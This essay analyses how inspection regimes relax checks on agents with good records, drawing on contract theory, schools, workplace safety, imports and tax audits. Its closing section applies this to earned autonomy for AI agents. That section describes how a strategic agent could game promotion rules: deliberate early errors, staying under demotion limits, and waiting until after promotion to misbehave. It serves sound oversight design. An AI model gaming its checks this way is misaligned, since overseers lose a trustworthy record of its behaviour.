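In some models of long-term contracts, the best scheme monitors an agent less as the agent gains more to lose, which seems to support ending checks. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer can choose any kind of monitoring, at a cost that rises with its precision, and commit to a plan for using the results. The wage is fixed, so the employer can motivate the worker only by threatening dismissal.

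In the best plan, the employer waits for a signal of shirking and dismisses the worker as soon as one arrives. The signal can be wrong, so a worker who never shirks can still be dismissed. Over time, the signals become rarer and more precise, and the risk of dismissal falls so quickly that a worker has some chance of keeping the job forever.

A worker makes an effort if shirking would raise the yearly risk of dismissal by at least *k*/*V*, where *k* is what the worker saves by shirking for a year and *V* is the total value of keeping the job. Suppose *k* is 1, the interest rate is 10%, and the job is worth 2 a year to a worker who makes an effort. If that worker faces a constant 10% risk of wrongful dismissal each year, *V* is 10, and shirkers must face a dismissal risk of at least 20% to be deterred. If more precise monitoring cuts the risk of wrongful dismissal to 0.5%, *V* rises to about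 19, and a dismissal risk of about 6% is enough to deter shirking.

But the shirker's risk never falls to zero. Even a job that an honest worker was certain to keep would be worth only 20, so shirking would still have to raise the risk of dismissal by 5 percentage points a year. In Wong's scheme, the danger almost disappears only for honest workers. The employer doesn't save money in the long run either, because the increasing precision eventually makes monitoring more expensive. The employer accepts that cost because workers who received frequent signals would know more about where they stand and could use this information to decide when to shirk.

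Wong also considers an employer that doesn't need effort all the time. The best plan then begins with a trial period of fixed length, during which monitoring again becomes rarer and more precise. Some versions end the trial with either dismissal or tenure, and others continue with steady monitoring until a good signal brings tenure or a bad one brings dismissal. Monitoring stops at tenure, but tenured workers shirk permanently. The prospect of doing so motivates them before tenure, so an inspector that wants graduates to comply can't use this reward.

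In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, Chen, Sun and Xiao (2020) study a company that hires a contractor to prevent accidents. They describe how the Thai bank Kbank occasionally sent its own technicians to work alongside the outside firm that supported its computer systems. In their model, the company can guarantee effort by monitoring the contractor, or it can promise payments and reduce them after each accident. Accidents still happen when the contractor is careful, but less often.

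Suppose care costs the contractor 10 a year and prevents one accident a year on average. Without monitoring, the company can motivate care only if each accident costs the contractor at least 10 in promised payments. It therefore has to monitor whenever the contractor has less than 10 to lose. The promised amount grows with interest during monitoring, and monitoring stops when the amount reaches 10. At an annual interest rate of 0.1, monitoring lasts about a year if an accident reduces the promised payments from 19 to 9, and about seven years if an accident leaves the contractor with 5.

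In this model, monitoring stops and the contractor remains careful, because accidents are visible and cost the contractor money, so they take the place of occasional checks. If care prevented only one accident every ten years, each accident would have to cost the contractor 100 instead of 10. If care had no visible effect, monitoring would have to be permanent. Even when monitoring stops, a run of accidents can always bring it back. Chen and colleagues find that the company should monitor all the time if monitoring is cheap enough.

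Other models give less support to a steady reduction in monitoring. Piskorski and Westerfield (2016), in *Optimal dynamic contracts with moral hazard and costly monitoring*, found that the best intensity of monitoring can both rise and fall as past performance improves. Barbos (2019), in *Dynamic contracts with random monitoring*, studied an agent with more tasks than the employer can evaluate. In this model, some agents earn a reward when a random check shows they complied, and the reward shrinks as they grow richer.

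The largest savings come from Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*. A planner repeatedly gives a resource, such as computing time in a non-profit organisation, to whichever agent reports the greatest need. The planner can't charge or fine anyone, but can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true need. Auditing with a fixed probability requires many audits to prevent large losses from exaggerated reports. Their adaptive scheme keeps the total loss below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, while the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the limit on expected audits. Dai and colleagues also prove that a planner can't keep losses low without some audits.

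The compliance condition suggests why so few checks can be enough. Suppose an agent in the running example doesn't discount the future and knows how many periods remain. With *n* periods left, it would lose 40 + 5*n* by failing an inspection, so the required audit rate is 10/(40 + 5*n*).

| Periods still to come | Lowest audit rate that deters |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 11.1% |
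| 0 | 25% |

Over a thousand periods, these rates add up to about ten checks, and over a million periods to about 24. The rate is lowest at the start and rises towards the end, which is the reverse of a graduated scheme. The length of the record matters less here than the number of periods left. An inspector who relaxes checks for experienced employees should therefore be careful with those who are about to retire.

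### Checks and good will

Another objection is that checks can weaken the honesty they are meant to protect, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who would have behaved well out of good will may take a check as a sign of distrust and do only what the rules require.

The best-known experiment is by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent has 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to give to a principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld found that agents gave less on average when the principal imposed one, even though a minimum should increase what selfish agents give, since they would otherwise give nothing. They concluded that people resented the distrust.

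Whether control is worthwhile depends on the size of this reaction. Suppose half the agents would give nothing if left free, and the other half would give 40. A minimum of 10 raises the selfish agents' gift to 10. If the generous agents cut theirs to 25 in response, the average falls from 20 to 17.5. If they cut it only to 35, the average rises to 22.5, so control is worthwhile even though the generous agents give less.

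Later experiments mostly resemble the second case. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a note also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tried and failed to replicate one of the original treatments. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then repeated two treatments four times, with 476 participants in total. They confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits.

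Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, and got answers similar to those in Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire. To find out why these answers differed from people's behaviour, they ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they did. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to react more strongly against control when reacting costs them nothing, so surveys may exaggerate the effect of control on paid work.

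Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that results also differ between countries and suggest that institutions may affect how people respond to control. Outside the laboratory, *Cleaning House* examined 392 restaurants whose owners introduced software to detect staff theft and found less theft and higher productivity.

A minimum transfer isn't an audit, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about residual checks. Dickinson and Villeval (2008), in *Does monitoring decrease work effort?*, studied monitoring itself. Most of their participants worked harder when the principal monitored them more. They also found some evidence that effort fell when monitoring went above a certain level, and that personal contact between principal and participant contributed to the drop. These results favour moderate checks over heavy ones.

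In the running example, an honest graduate whose good will is crowded out becomes strategic. At an audit rate of 12%, strategic agents comply too, so the inspector loses little unless it also relied on things it doesn't check, such as extra effort or warnings about problems. At 5%, strategic graduates violate, and any honest ones that take offence join them. Checks that offend honest graduates but are too rare to deter strategic ones can therefore be worse than no checks.

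How an inspector selects agents may also matter. An agent checked because of a suspicion learns that someone distrusts it, whereas being picked in a lottery that covers every graduate, including senior ones, is not a sign of distrust.

### Why inspectors stop checking

Even if residual checks are worthwhile, the inspector may not keep them up, because checks that deter violations find nothing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops Polinsky's 1980 argument about enforcers who are paid for each detection. Strong deterrence reduces their income, so they may be unwilling to monitor enough to achieve it. Paying for inspections instead of detections removes this problem, but a manager looking for savings may still see a long run of clean results as proof that the checks are unnecessary.

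The number of graduates also grows. Suppose ten agents graduate each period and each keeps its status for 100 periods. The inspector eventually has 1,000 graduates and needs about 118 checks per period to deter them. If its budget allows only 100, about 15% fewer, the inspection rate falls to 10% and every strategic graduate profits from violating. The inspector would do better to limit the number of graduates to about 850, the most that 100 checks can deter, and keep the other agents under closer monitoring paid for separately.

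People who look for something that almost never appears also tend to lose concentration. Dickens and colleagues describe the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, which had to close because so many operators slept in the control room, and whose owners spent about $14 million a month on replacement power. If bored inspectors miss half the violations they should find, the required audit rate doubles to 23.5%. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by secretly planting test violations among the real cases, which gives inspectors something to find.

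Agents also form their own view of how well the inspector is working. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a lack of audits makes firms doubt their inspector, while a clean audit, one that finds nothing, has the opposite effect because it shows that the inspector can still check. Neither adds to the inspector's list of violations.

The graduate that starts to violate after eight periods without an audit does so because it suspects that its inspector can manage an audit rate of only 2% instead of 15%. A single audit then would raise its estimate of the rate from 11.7% to 14.4%, and the estimate would take another 14 periods without an audit to fall below the threshold again. Audits that find nothing still maintain the inspector's reputation, so an agency that publishes only the violations it finds loses this benefit.

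The paper also compares inspectorates that start with the same average audit rate but differ in how badly they can fail. Suppose the weak inspector in this example audited at 8% instead of 2%, and the strong one at 14.3% instead of 15%. The graduate would begin with the same estimate of 13.7%, but would violate after 26 silent periods instead of eight. A small protected budget for residual checks can therefore be worth more than the same money spent on making a good inspectorate slightly better.

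Long relationships can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. In the model, a firm leaves after its first detected violation. Strategic firms with weak inspectors last longer, so a growing share of the remaining strategic firms have weak inspectors. An agency that judges its local offices by how many firms stay in good standing could reward the offices that check least.

### What random checks show about the whole population

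Random checks also let the inspector estimate what share of graduates are violating, which targeted checks can't do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graduates are violating, and the inspector can make 100 checks. It has a list of 100 suspicious graduates, of whom 30 are violating. Checking everyone on the list catches 30 violators, while random checks would catch five on average. But the inspector can't use the 30% violation rate on the list to work out that 20 of the other 900 graduates are also violating. Finding five violators in 100 random checks would give an estimate of 5% for all graduates, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

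Targeting also lets strategic agents avoid inspection. An agent that knows what the inspector considers suspicious can avoid fitting that description, and its audit rate is then zero. If the inspector uses past catches to decide where to look next, it will keep looking in the same places and may never learn about a new kind of violation. The remedy is to make random checks frequent enough to deter graduates outside the targeted group, and to add targeted checks to them.

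The audit rate that deters graduates may differ from the rate that produces useful statistics. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of graduates are violating, an inspector needs about 300 random checks with no failures. With 1,000 graduates, that takes about three periods at a rate of 11.8% and 15 periods at 2%.

When there are many graduates, an audit rate too low to deter violations can still reveal them quickly. Suppose the inspector has underestimated what graduates gain from violations, and all 100 graduates violate in every period. At an audit rate of 2%, catching any particular graduate would take 50 periods on average, but the chance of catching at least one in the first period is 87%. The inspector can then raise the rate for everyone. An inspector with only a few graduates to watch needs a higher rate to detect violations as quickly.

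## What happened when real schemes relaxed their checks

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, grades schools as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. From 2012 to 2020, the Department for Education exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspections to spare them the burden. Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group. In 2018/19 it inspected 11% of the exempt schools.

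Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that, of the 3,900 schools that held the top grade when the exemption from routine inspection began, about 1,900 lost it, 570 kept it after an inspection, and 1,400 kept it because nobody inspected them. In 2021/22, after routine visits resumed, Ofsted gave 371 formerly exempt schools a full graded inspection, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% kept the top grade, 62% dropped to good, and 21% dropped further.

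Results improved over the next two years. The table uses figures from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) for all schools with a given previous grade, so the outstanding group includes some nurseries and special schools, which were never exempt.

| | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded inspections of outstanding schools | 419 | 579 | 1,214 |
| Kept the grade | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Dropped to good | 61% | 66% | 55% |
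| Dropped below good | 22% | 13% | 6% |
| Previously good schools that dropped below good | 39% | 25% | 22% |

Over the three years together, 30% of the formerly exempt schools kept their grade at a graded inspection.

### How much of the fall was decline?

A school could lose the top grade without getting any worse, because the standard had changed. When the exemption ended, 82% of outstanding schools had not been inspected under either of the two most recent frameworks. About a fifth had last been graded under a lighter form of inspection that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. The framework introduced in 2019 put more weight on the curriculum and, Whittaker reports in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, set a higher bar for the top grade.

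Outstanding schools that were never exempt give a rough idea of the new framework's effect. According to Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020*, 84% of them kept the grade in 2019/20, the framework's first year, compared with 93% the year before. That drop is far too small to explain what happened to the exempt schools. But the comparison is imperfect, because the never-exempt schools were mainly nurseries and special schools, and outstanding schools on the regular cycle usually got shorter inspections that rarely changed a grade.

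The shorter inspections of 2023/24 allow a fairer comparison, because both groups faced the same framework. Inspectors doubted that the school still deserved its grade in 38% of visits to formerly exempt schools and 26% of visits to other outstanding schools. The two groups contained different kinds of school, so the 12-point gap is only a rough estimate of the exemption's effect. The 26% rate among the other schools suggests that many of the exempt schools would have lost the grade even without the exemption.

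The order of the inspections also distorts the yearly figures, because Ofsted started with the schools it had left alone the longest. Among secondary schools, these did better than the rest, although they should have done worst if schools decline steadily without inspections. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, looked at the 104 formerly exempt secondary schools inspected in 2021/22. Of those that had gone 14 years or more between inspections, 35% kept the grade, which implies about 15% for the rest. This doesn't prove that long gaps are harmless, because a school could go that long without a visit only if its data never caused alarm, and these schools also had better exam results than the others.

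The rise from 16% to 39% also may not mean that Ofsted had reached schools with less time to decline, because previously good schools, which were never exempt, did better each year too. Ofsted told Whittaker that there was "no clear reason" for the increase, but that its events explaining the framework to outstanding schools might have helped. Others pointed to the fading effects of the pandemic, or to inspectors becoming reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death.

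The best evidence of real decline is the share of schools that fell by more than one grade, since a higher bar for "outstanding" doesn't explain a fall below "good". In 2021/22, 21% of the formerly exempt primary schools fell below good, while 10% of all primary schools were below good at their latest inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%. Ofsted warns that these aren't like-for-like comparisons, but primary schools once rated outstanding should not have had twice the average share below good.

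Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times from their data without finding enough cause to visit. Its targeting may not have separated weak schools from strong ones very well. Ofsted reported that 16% of the exempt schools it inspected in 2018/19 kept their grade, and it had chosen most of those schools because of concerns. Three years later, 17% of the schools that had raised no serious concern kept theirs, though under a stricter framework. If Ofsted had chosen half of its 2018/19 visits at random, it could have used about 190 inspections to estimate how many exempt schools still deserved their grade, years before the exemption ended.

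### Workplaces that left the inspection list

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has exempted worksites with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections if they join its Voluntary Protection Programs. To join, a site must have injury rates below its industry's average and pass a review in which three to five staff spend about four days there. Members of the top tier, called Star, get a new review every three to five years and report their own injury rates annually. OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

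*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examines how OSHA responded at 30 member sites where workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites withdrew, and OSHA put another five on probation for a year. It let 17 stay until their next regular review and had not finished investigating the other three. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, including seven serious ones and one concerning errors in its injury records.

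Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 9% of the 1,834 members had injury rates above their industry's average. Another 4% had been cited for serious, wilful or repeated violations after an accident, complaint or referral. Most of these sites stayed in the programme. OSHA's policy let the agency wait up to four years before acting on high injury rates, and another two before removing the site.

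Slow demotion weakens the incentive meant to keep members safe. In the running example, an agent that loses its status six periods later than usual values the loss at 24 instead of 45, so the lowest audit rate that deters it rises from 11.8% to 15.6%. If the agent is never demoted, the rate goes back to 25%.

Some of the sites with high injury rates may have been unlucky. If the industry average is 2.4 injuries a year per 100 workers, a site with 50 workers whose true rate is half that still has about an 11% chance of exceeding the average over three years. Luck is a poor explanation for larger sites. For an equally safe site with 145 workers, the median size of a member site in 2008, the chance is about 2%. OSHA replied to the inspector general that injury rates are one of many factors it considers, and that the vast majority of members have exemplary systems.

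The rates were also unreliable, partly because members report their own. At 35% of the sites for which it had data, GAO found that the reported rates differed from those OSHA noted during its visits. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees told the auditors that managers used the programme's injury targets to pressure workers not to report injuries. A site that honestly recorded a few injuries could therefore look worse than a dangerous site that hid its injuries.

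An agency that exempts more sites to save inspections still needs staff to review them. Membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 to 2,174 sites, while the national office set recruitment targets for each region. Several regional administrators said they would struggle to expand further with their existing resources. By 2012, the reviews of 11% of members were late, some by more than a year.

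The audits show that OSHA often failed to demote members that no longer seemed to qualify, but neither shows that sites became more dangerous after joining. OSHA pointed out that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, but low rates were a condition of entry, and OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programme. Only 34% of members gave complete answers to a survey OSHA commissioned to measure the programme's effects.

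### Imports that stay on the list

Australia's Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme reduces checks without ending them. It works like the country's checks on risk food, except that each product has a single reduced rate. A computer randomly selects lines of a consignment at that rate, where a line is one product on the import declaration.

The Department of Agriculture has published settings ranging from three to ten passes and from 5% to 50% random inspection. The table shows four of them. The last two columns apply the mathematics of Dodge's plan, assuming that inspections find every bad line. The first is for an ordinary supplier whose lines fail at random 2% of the time, and the second is for a strategic supplier that sends bad lines only while inspection is at the reduced rate.

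| Product | Passes needed | Rate afterwards | Lines inspected, ordinary supplier | Bad lines that get through, strategic supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dried apricots | 3 | 5% | 5% | 83% |
| Dried dates | 10 | 10% | 12% | 45% |
| Avocados from New Zealand | 8 | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Cherries from New Zealand | 5 | 50% | 53% | 14% |

The settings for dried apricots make sense if most infestations are accidents and do little harm, but would be reckless if suppliers could gain much by sending infested fruit. The department does inspect fresh fruit at higher rates than most dried products. Its newer page, from June 2025, explains the rule but no longer lists the settings for each product, though an importer can still estimate them by counting its own inspections.

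Lois Ransom, who was in charge of Australia's plant imports, reported early results from the country's scheme in NAPPO's *Proceedings International Symposium for Risk-Based Sampling*, from a 2017 meeting of plant-health agencies. Before green coffee beans joined the scheme, 66 of 2,827 consignments (2.3%) had failed. Most products in the scheme had kept a good record since it began in 2013. In 2017 the scheme saved 11,608 inspections, more than 5,500 hours of inspectors' time, and over A$1.05 million for importers. Ransom also reported that staff and Australian growers suspected the scheme of letting pests through.

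The savings are only about A$90 for each inspection avoided, which may be too little to influence how an importer chooses its suppliers or treats its goods. In Rossiter and Hester's model, graduated inspection worked poorly when inspections cost the importer little. Rossiter, Mody and colleagues reported a similar result in *Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, a field trial of graduated rules on imports of peat and vegetable seeds. From inspection data and interviews with importers and customs brokers, they found small cost savings and little evidence that anyone changed their behaviour. The trial also had communication and computer system problems, so some importers may not have understood what they could gain.

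A supplier can also earn a good record because inspectors miss its infestations. Inspectors normally examine 600 items from a large consignment, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a pest if 0.5% of the items are infested. If only 0.1% are infested, the chance falls to about 45%. A supplier with that level of infestation in every consignment would pass three inspections in a row about one time in six. Under the settings for dried apricots, about 89% of its consignments would get through, compared with 55% if inspectors checked them all.

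Barnes and colleagues analysed this problem for the Australian government. Their formulas include the sensitivity of the inspection, and give both the probability that contaminated goods get through and the likely amount if they do. An inspector can use them to choose settings that limit both.

The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry has continued to relax the scheme. After compliance improved, it reduced the number of passes needed for several powdered spices from five to three and lowered their inspection rates. It also scheduled three more products, including fresh garlic, to join in August 2026. It still inspects these goods at random, so it can find out whether the changes were a mistake.

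### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies a similar idea to whole countries, where one missed violation could be far more serious. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. A state can earn fewer routine visits if it accepts an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access, and if the agency reaches the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The agency reconsiders this conclusion every year.

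For spent reactor fuel, the agency normally aims to detect a diversion within three months, because a state that already had the right equipment could extract the plutonium in about that time. After the broader conclusion, the agency can extend this target to a year. The extension depends on the agency's finding that the state has no secret plant for extracting the plutonium. In return for fewer routine visits, inspectors make some visits at random times and at short notice.

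This differs from the English exemption in two ways. A state must give inspectors more access to earn its lighter schedule, so other ways of finding violations improve as routine visits become rarer. The evidence also lasts, since missing fuel is still missing at the next inspection. But the agency keeps the details of individual inspections confidential, so outsiders can't compare results before and after the relaxation. A clean record is also weaker evidence here than it would be for dried fruit, because a government that wanted a weapon could value it enough to behave well for many years to get it.

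### What a random inspection changes

None of these schemes relaxed checks for a random group of agents and kept them for the rest, which would be the best way to measure the effect. Some researchers have studied the reverse, where an agency chooses at random whom to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries that California's workplace-safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

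Both groups had faced the same chance of an inspection beforehand, so the study measures how a visit affects the workplace inspected and leaves out any deterrent effect on workplaces that only expect one. It also concerns workplaces in dangerous industries, which may have more to fix than members of the Voluntary Protection Programs. Still, it gives a reason to keep inspecting even if nobody cheats, since a visit can reveal hazards that managers hadn't noticed.

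Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 tax returns that the UK authorities had chosen at random for audit. About one filer in three had reported too little tax. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, and the extra amount came to one and a half times what the audits recovered. The effect shrank over time, and shrank faster for kinds of income that vary a lot from year to year.

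Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. Advani and colleagues think the main reason is that the authority learns from an audit what someone really earns, so a sharp drop in that person's reported income afterwards looks suspicious. This constraint weakens as real incomes move away from the audited figure. An inspection can therefore keep working for years if it gives the inspector a baseline, whereas in the running example it has no effect on the next period. In the US, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, also found that people reported more income in the three years after a random audit.

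A clean audit may lead people to report less income afterwards. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those who had to pay more tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they otherwise would have. Those whose audit led to no extra tax reported about 15% less. The tax authority had not chosen these people at random, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers allowed for other differences. One explanation is that some people had hidden income, saw the auditor miss it, and concluded that they could safely hide more.

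Laboratory experiments have found that compliance drops immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers' belief that a shell won't land in the same place twice. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, attribute the drop mainly to people misjudging the chance of another audit. Under a real scheme that guarantees a gap after each check, people would be right to expect no check during the gap. An inspector whose checks are random and independent may therefore have to demonstrate this, for example by sometimes checking the same agent again within days.

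### When more random inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Half of the plants received about twice as many inspections as usual, and the regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

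The regulator normally chooses which plants to inspect. Half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. It also reserves its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, and the random inspections found fewer of these. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator targets reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

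The compliance condition can explain why more inspections made so little difference. If a caught violator in the running example had no status to lose and received the penalty of 40 only one time in ten, its average penalty would be 4 even if detection were certain. It would gain 10 from the violation, so no inspection rate could deter it. Random checks can reveal violations that nobody suspected, but they deter violations only if the inspector acts on the results.

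The Indian result also shows that targeting can work well. Gujarat's regulator apparently had good information about which plants polluted most, while Ofsted's data gave little warning of which schools would lose their grade. An inspector can't know whether its targeting works without some random checks for comparison. The Gujarat experiment made that comparison, and the regulator's own choices did better than random selection.

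### Looking for agents that wait

To detect the waiting strategy, a researcher has to observe the same agent before and after graduation, with equally thorough checks and an unchanged standard. The English exemption does not meet several of these conditions. Many schools changed their headteacher and governors while exempt, so different people were often in charge by the time the school lost its grade. Ofsted notes that a lower grade may reflect changes made years earlier under different leadership. Neglect, staff turnover and a new standard could produce the same figures even if no one had planned to relax.

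The American workplace audits can't settle the question either, because they relied on the sites' self-reported injury rates, which can rise through bad luck or better reporting. A site that deliberately cut its safety spending after joining would look much like one that lost a good safety manager.

In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that large US corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. The timing fits firms that think another audit is unlikely at first and become careful again as it grows more likely. However, the audits weren't random, and firms may also have learned from them which arrangements auditors accept. The pattern is still hard to explain by carelessness alone, and it resembles the rise in air pollution on unmonitored days.

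Australia's import scheme could provide a much better test, because it randomly selects consignments from importers that have qualified and inspects them fully. If every supplier had a steady failure rate, those that qualified should fail no more often afterwards than suppliers did on average before, since the weakest would qualify less often. A higher rate after qualification would suggest that suppliers had waited for checks to relax before lowering their standards, or at least that they had become less careful. Suppose 2% of lines fail before qualification and 4% after. If 5% of 10,000 lines were inspected after qualification, about 20 of those 500 would fail, compared with ten if the rate had stayed at 2%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Comparing importers that changed suppliers with those that kept the same ones would then help to separate deliberate waiting from ordinary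 turnover.

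## Earned autonomy for AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or spending money. Its operator can log every action, so comparing its behaviour before and after graduation should be easier than it is for schools or importers. Most published proposals deal with the earlier problem of deciding when an agent has earned more freedom.

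*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. An agent could qualify for them if its reputation score were above a set threshold. In fields such as healthcare, permissions would depend on the risk. The system could revoke any permission automatically.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy for an AI agent. The agent starts by reading files and mail, then earns the right to draft, send messages and run code. To send messages, it needs a reputation score of at least 0.7 and a record free of incidents. At the top level it can spend money or delete things, but a human approves each such action in advance. One verified incident demotes the agent. The system audits the agent's claims at random because, in Su's view, predictable audits are no better than none when an agent games the rules.

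*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that promotion may require tests under stress and on unfamiliar inputs. It also allows demotion to be faster than promotion, with cool-down periods so that agents don't move back and forth between levels.

### One promotion rule in detail

Weber and Taneja give the most explicit rule. An agent holds a separate tier for each skill.

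| Tier | What the agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides it in dialogue |
| Sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every output |
| Draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carries out the skill alone | Steps in only for exceptions |

The system groups the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the share in each window that needed a human correction. To leave the sandbox or draft tier, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A human then authorises the promotion. The system demotes the agent without human approval if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the work looks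 too unfamiliar.

An agent that never needs a correction can't satisfy the improvement condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Suppose each window holds 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. An agent with a steady error rate of 2% would pass any given check about 34% of the time, by chance. An agent that knew the rule could pass by making a few deliberate mistakes early on and then stopping.

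The bigger problem comes after promotion. A correction normally enters the record only if a human reviews the output. Suppose humans review two of every 50 outputs from an autonomous agent, and the system demotes it when the correction rate exceeds 10%. Weber and Taneja's formula divides corrections by all outputs in the window, so the recorded rate can't go above 4% even if every output is bad. Dividing by reviewed outputs would fix this, but an estimate from two reviews is very noisy.

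Automatic checks continue at the top tier. The system scores every output on qualities such as grounding and actionability, and a drop in score can trigger a change of method or a demotion. The residual audit rate is therefore close to 100% for violations that the scorer recognises. For other violations, the rate depends on how much human review remains, and the rule sets no minimum. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, but these are meant to test whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

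The rule assumes an agent whose error rate drifts. When quality falls, the system considers whether the human's methods have changed, the agent has got worse, or the evaluation criteria have shifted. It doesn't consider whether the agent behaved well only until its promotion. The demotion limit also tolerates some failures so that ordinary noise doesn't get an agent demoted. With a 10% limit, a strategic agent could let five bad outputs through in every window of 50 and stay autonomous, even if people reviewed everything. Su's rule, which demotes an agent after one verified incident, is safer for serious violations.

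Weber and Taneja's pilot measured output quality, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule selects the right agents, and the higher score is little evidence either way.

### Does a penalty matter to the agent?

A fine deters a firm because the firm wants to keep its money, but an inspector can't assume that a penalty will affect how an AI agent behaves. If the model's weights stay fixed, a penalty can change the agent's behaviour only through its memory, its instructions or the resources it receives.

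Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks. Telling the models about incentives had no detectable effect on their success. A policy that changed the resources they received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That result shows that resources help, but not that agents work harder to earn them. In Su's simulation, the full scheme cut the share of success claims that were false from 33% to 12%, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

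Training is a more promising route. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. A reward counts as an incentive if training on it makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the models care about rewards in any human sense.

Their equations have the same structure as the inspection game, including the penalty paradox, but also account for the auditor's losses from false alarms. If the auditor in the running example lost a further 5 each time it checked a sound answer, the misbehaviour rate would rise from 10% to 28%, because checking would be worthwhile only if violations were more common.

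Agarwal and colleagues use a third program to keep the two models from settling into this equilibrium, by adjusting both sets of rewards as the models learn. On a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives. Penalties can therefore shape the behaviour of an AI system that has no reason to fear them, but only for the kinds of violation the auditor finds.

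Demotion is useful even if the agent doesn't care about it, because an agent can't misuse a permission it no longer has. In the running example, no audit rate deters an agent that cares about neither the penalty nor its status, but the rate still affects how soon demotion stops it. If the agent violates in every period, it is stopped after an average of 8.5 violations at an audit rate of 11.8%, and after an average of two at 50%. The inspector should therefore choose the rate based on how many violations it can tolerate, and doesn't need to consider how much the agent values its status.

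### Does the agent value the future?

Su argues that an agent's discount factor is a property of the system around the model, not of the model's weights. Memory, a continuing account and a record that affects later permissions all give the agent a stake in its future, and deleting them sets the discount factor to zero.

In a graduated scheme, an agent with no future has nothing to gain by waiting until after the trial to misbehave, so its behaviour in the trial is more informative. But it also has no status to lose, so in the running example the audit rate needed to deter it after graduation goes back up from 11.8% to 25%. Giving an agent a long memory makes it easier to deter after graduation, but also more willing to wait during the trial.

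An agent might care how its actions in training will shape later models, which could give it a motive to wait even if its operator wipes its memory after every task.

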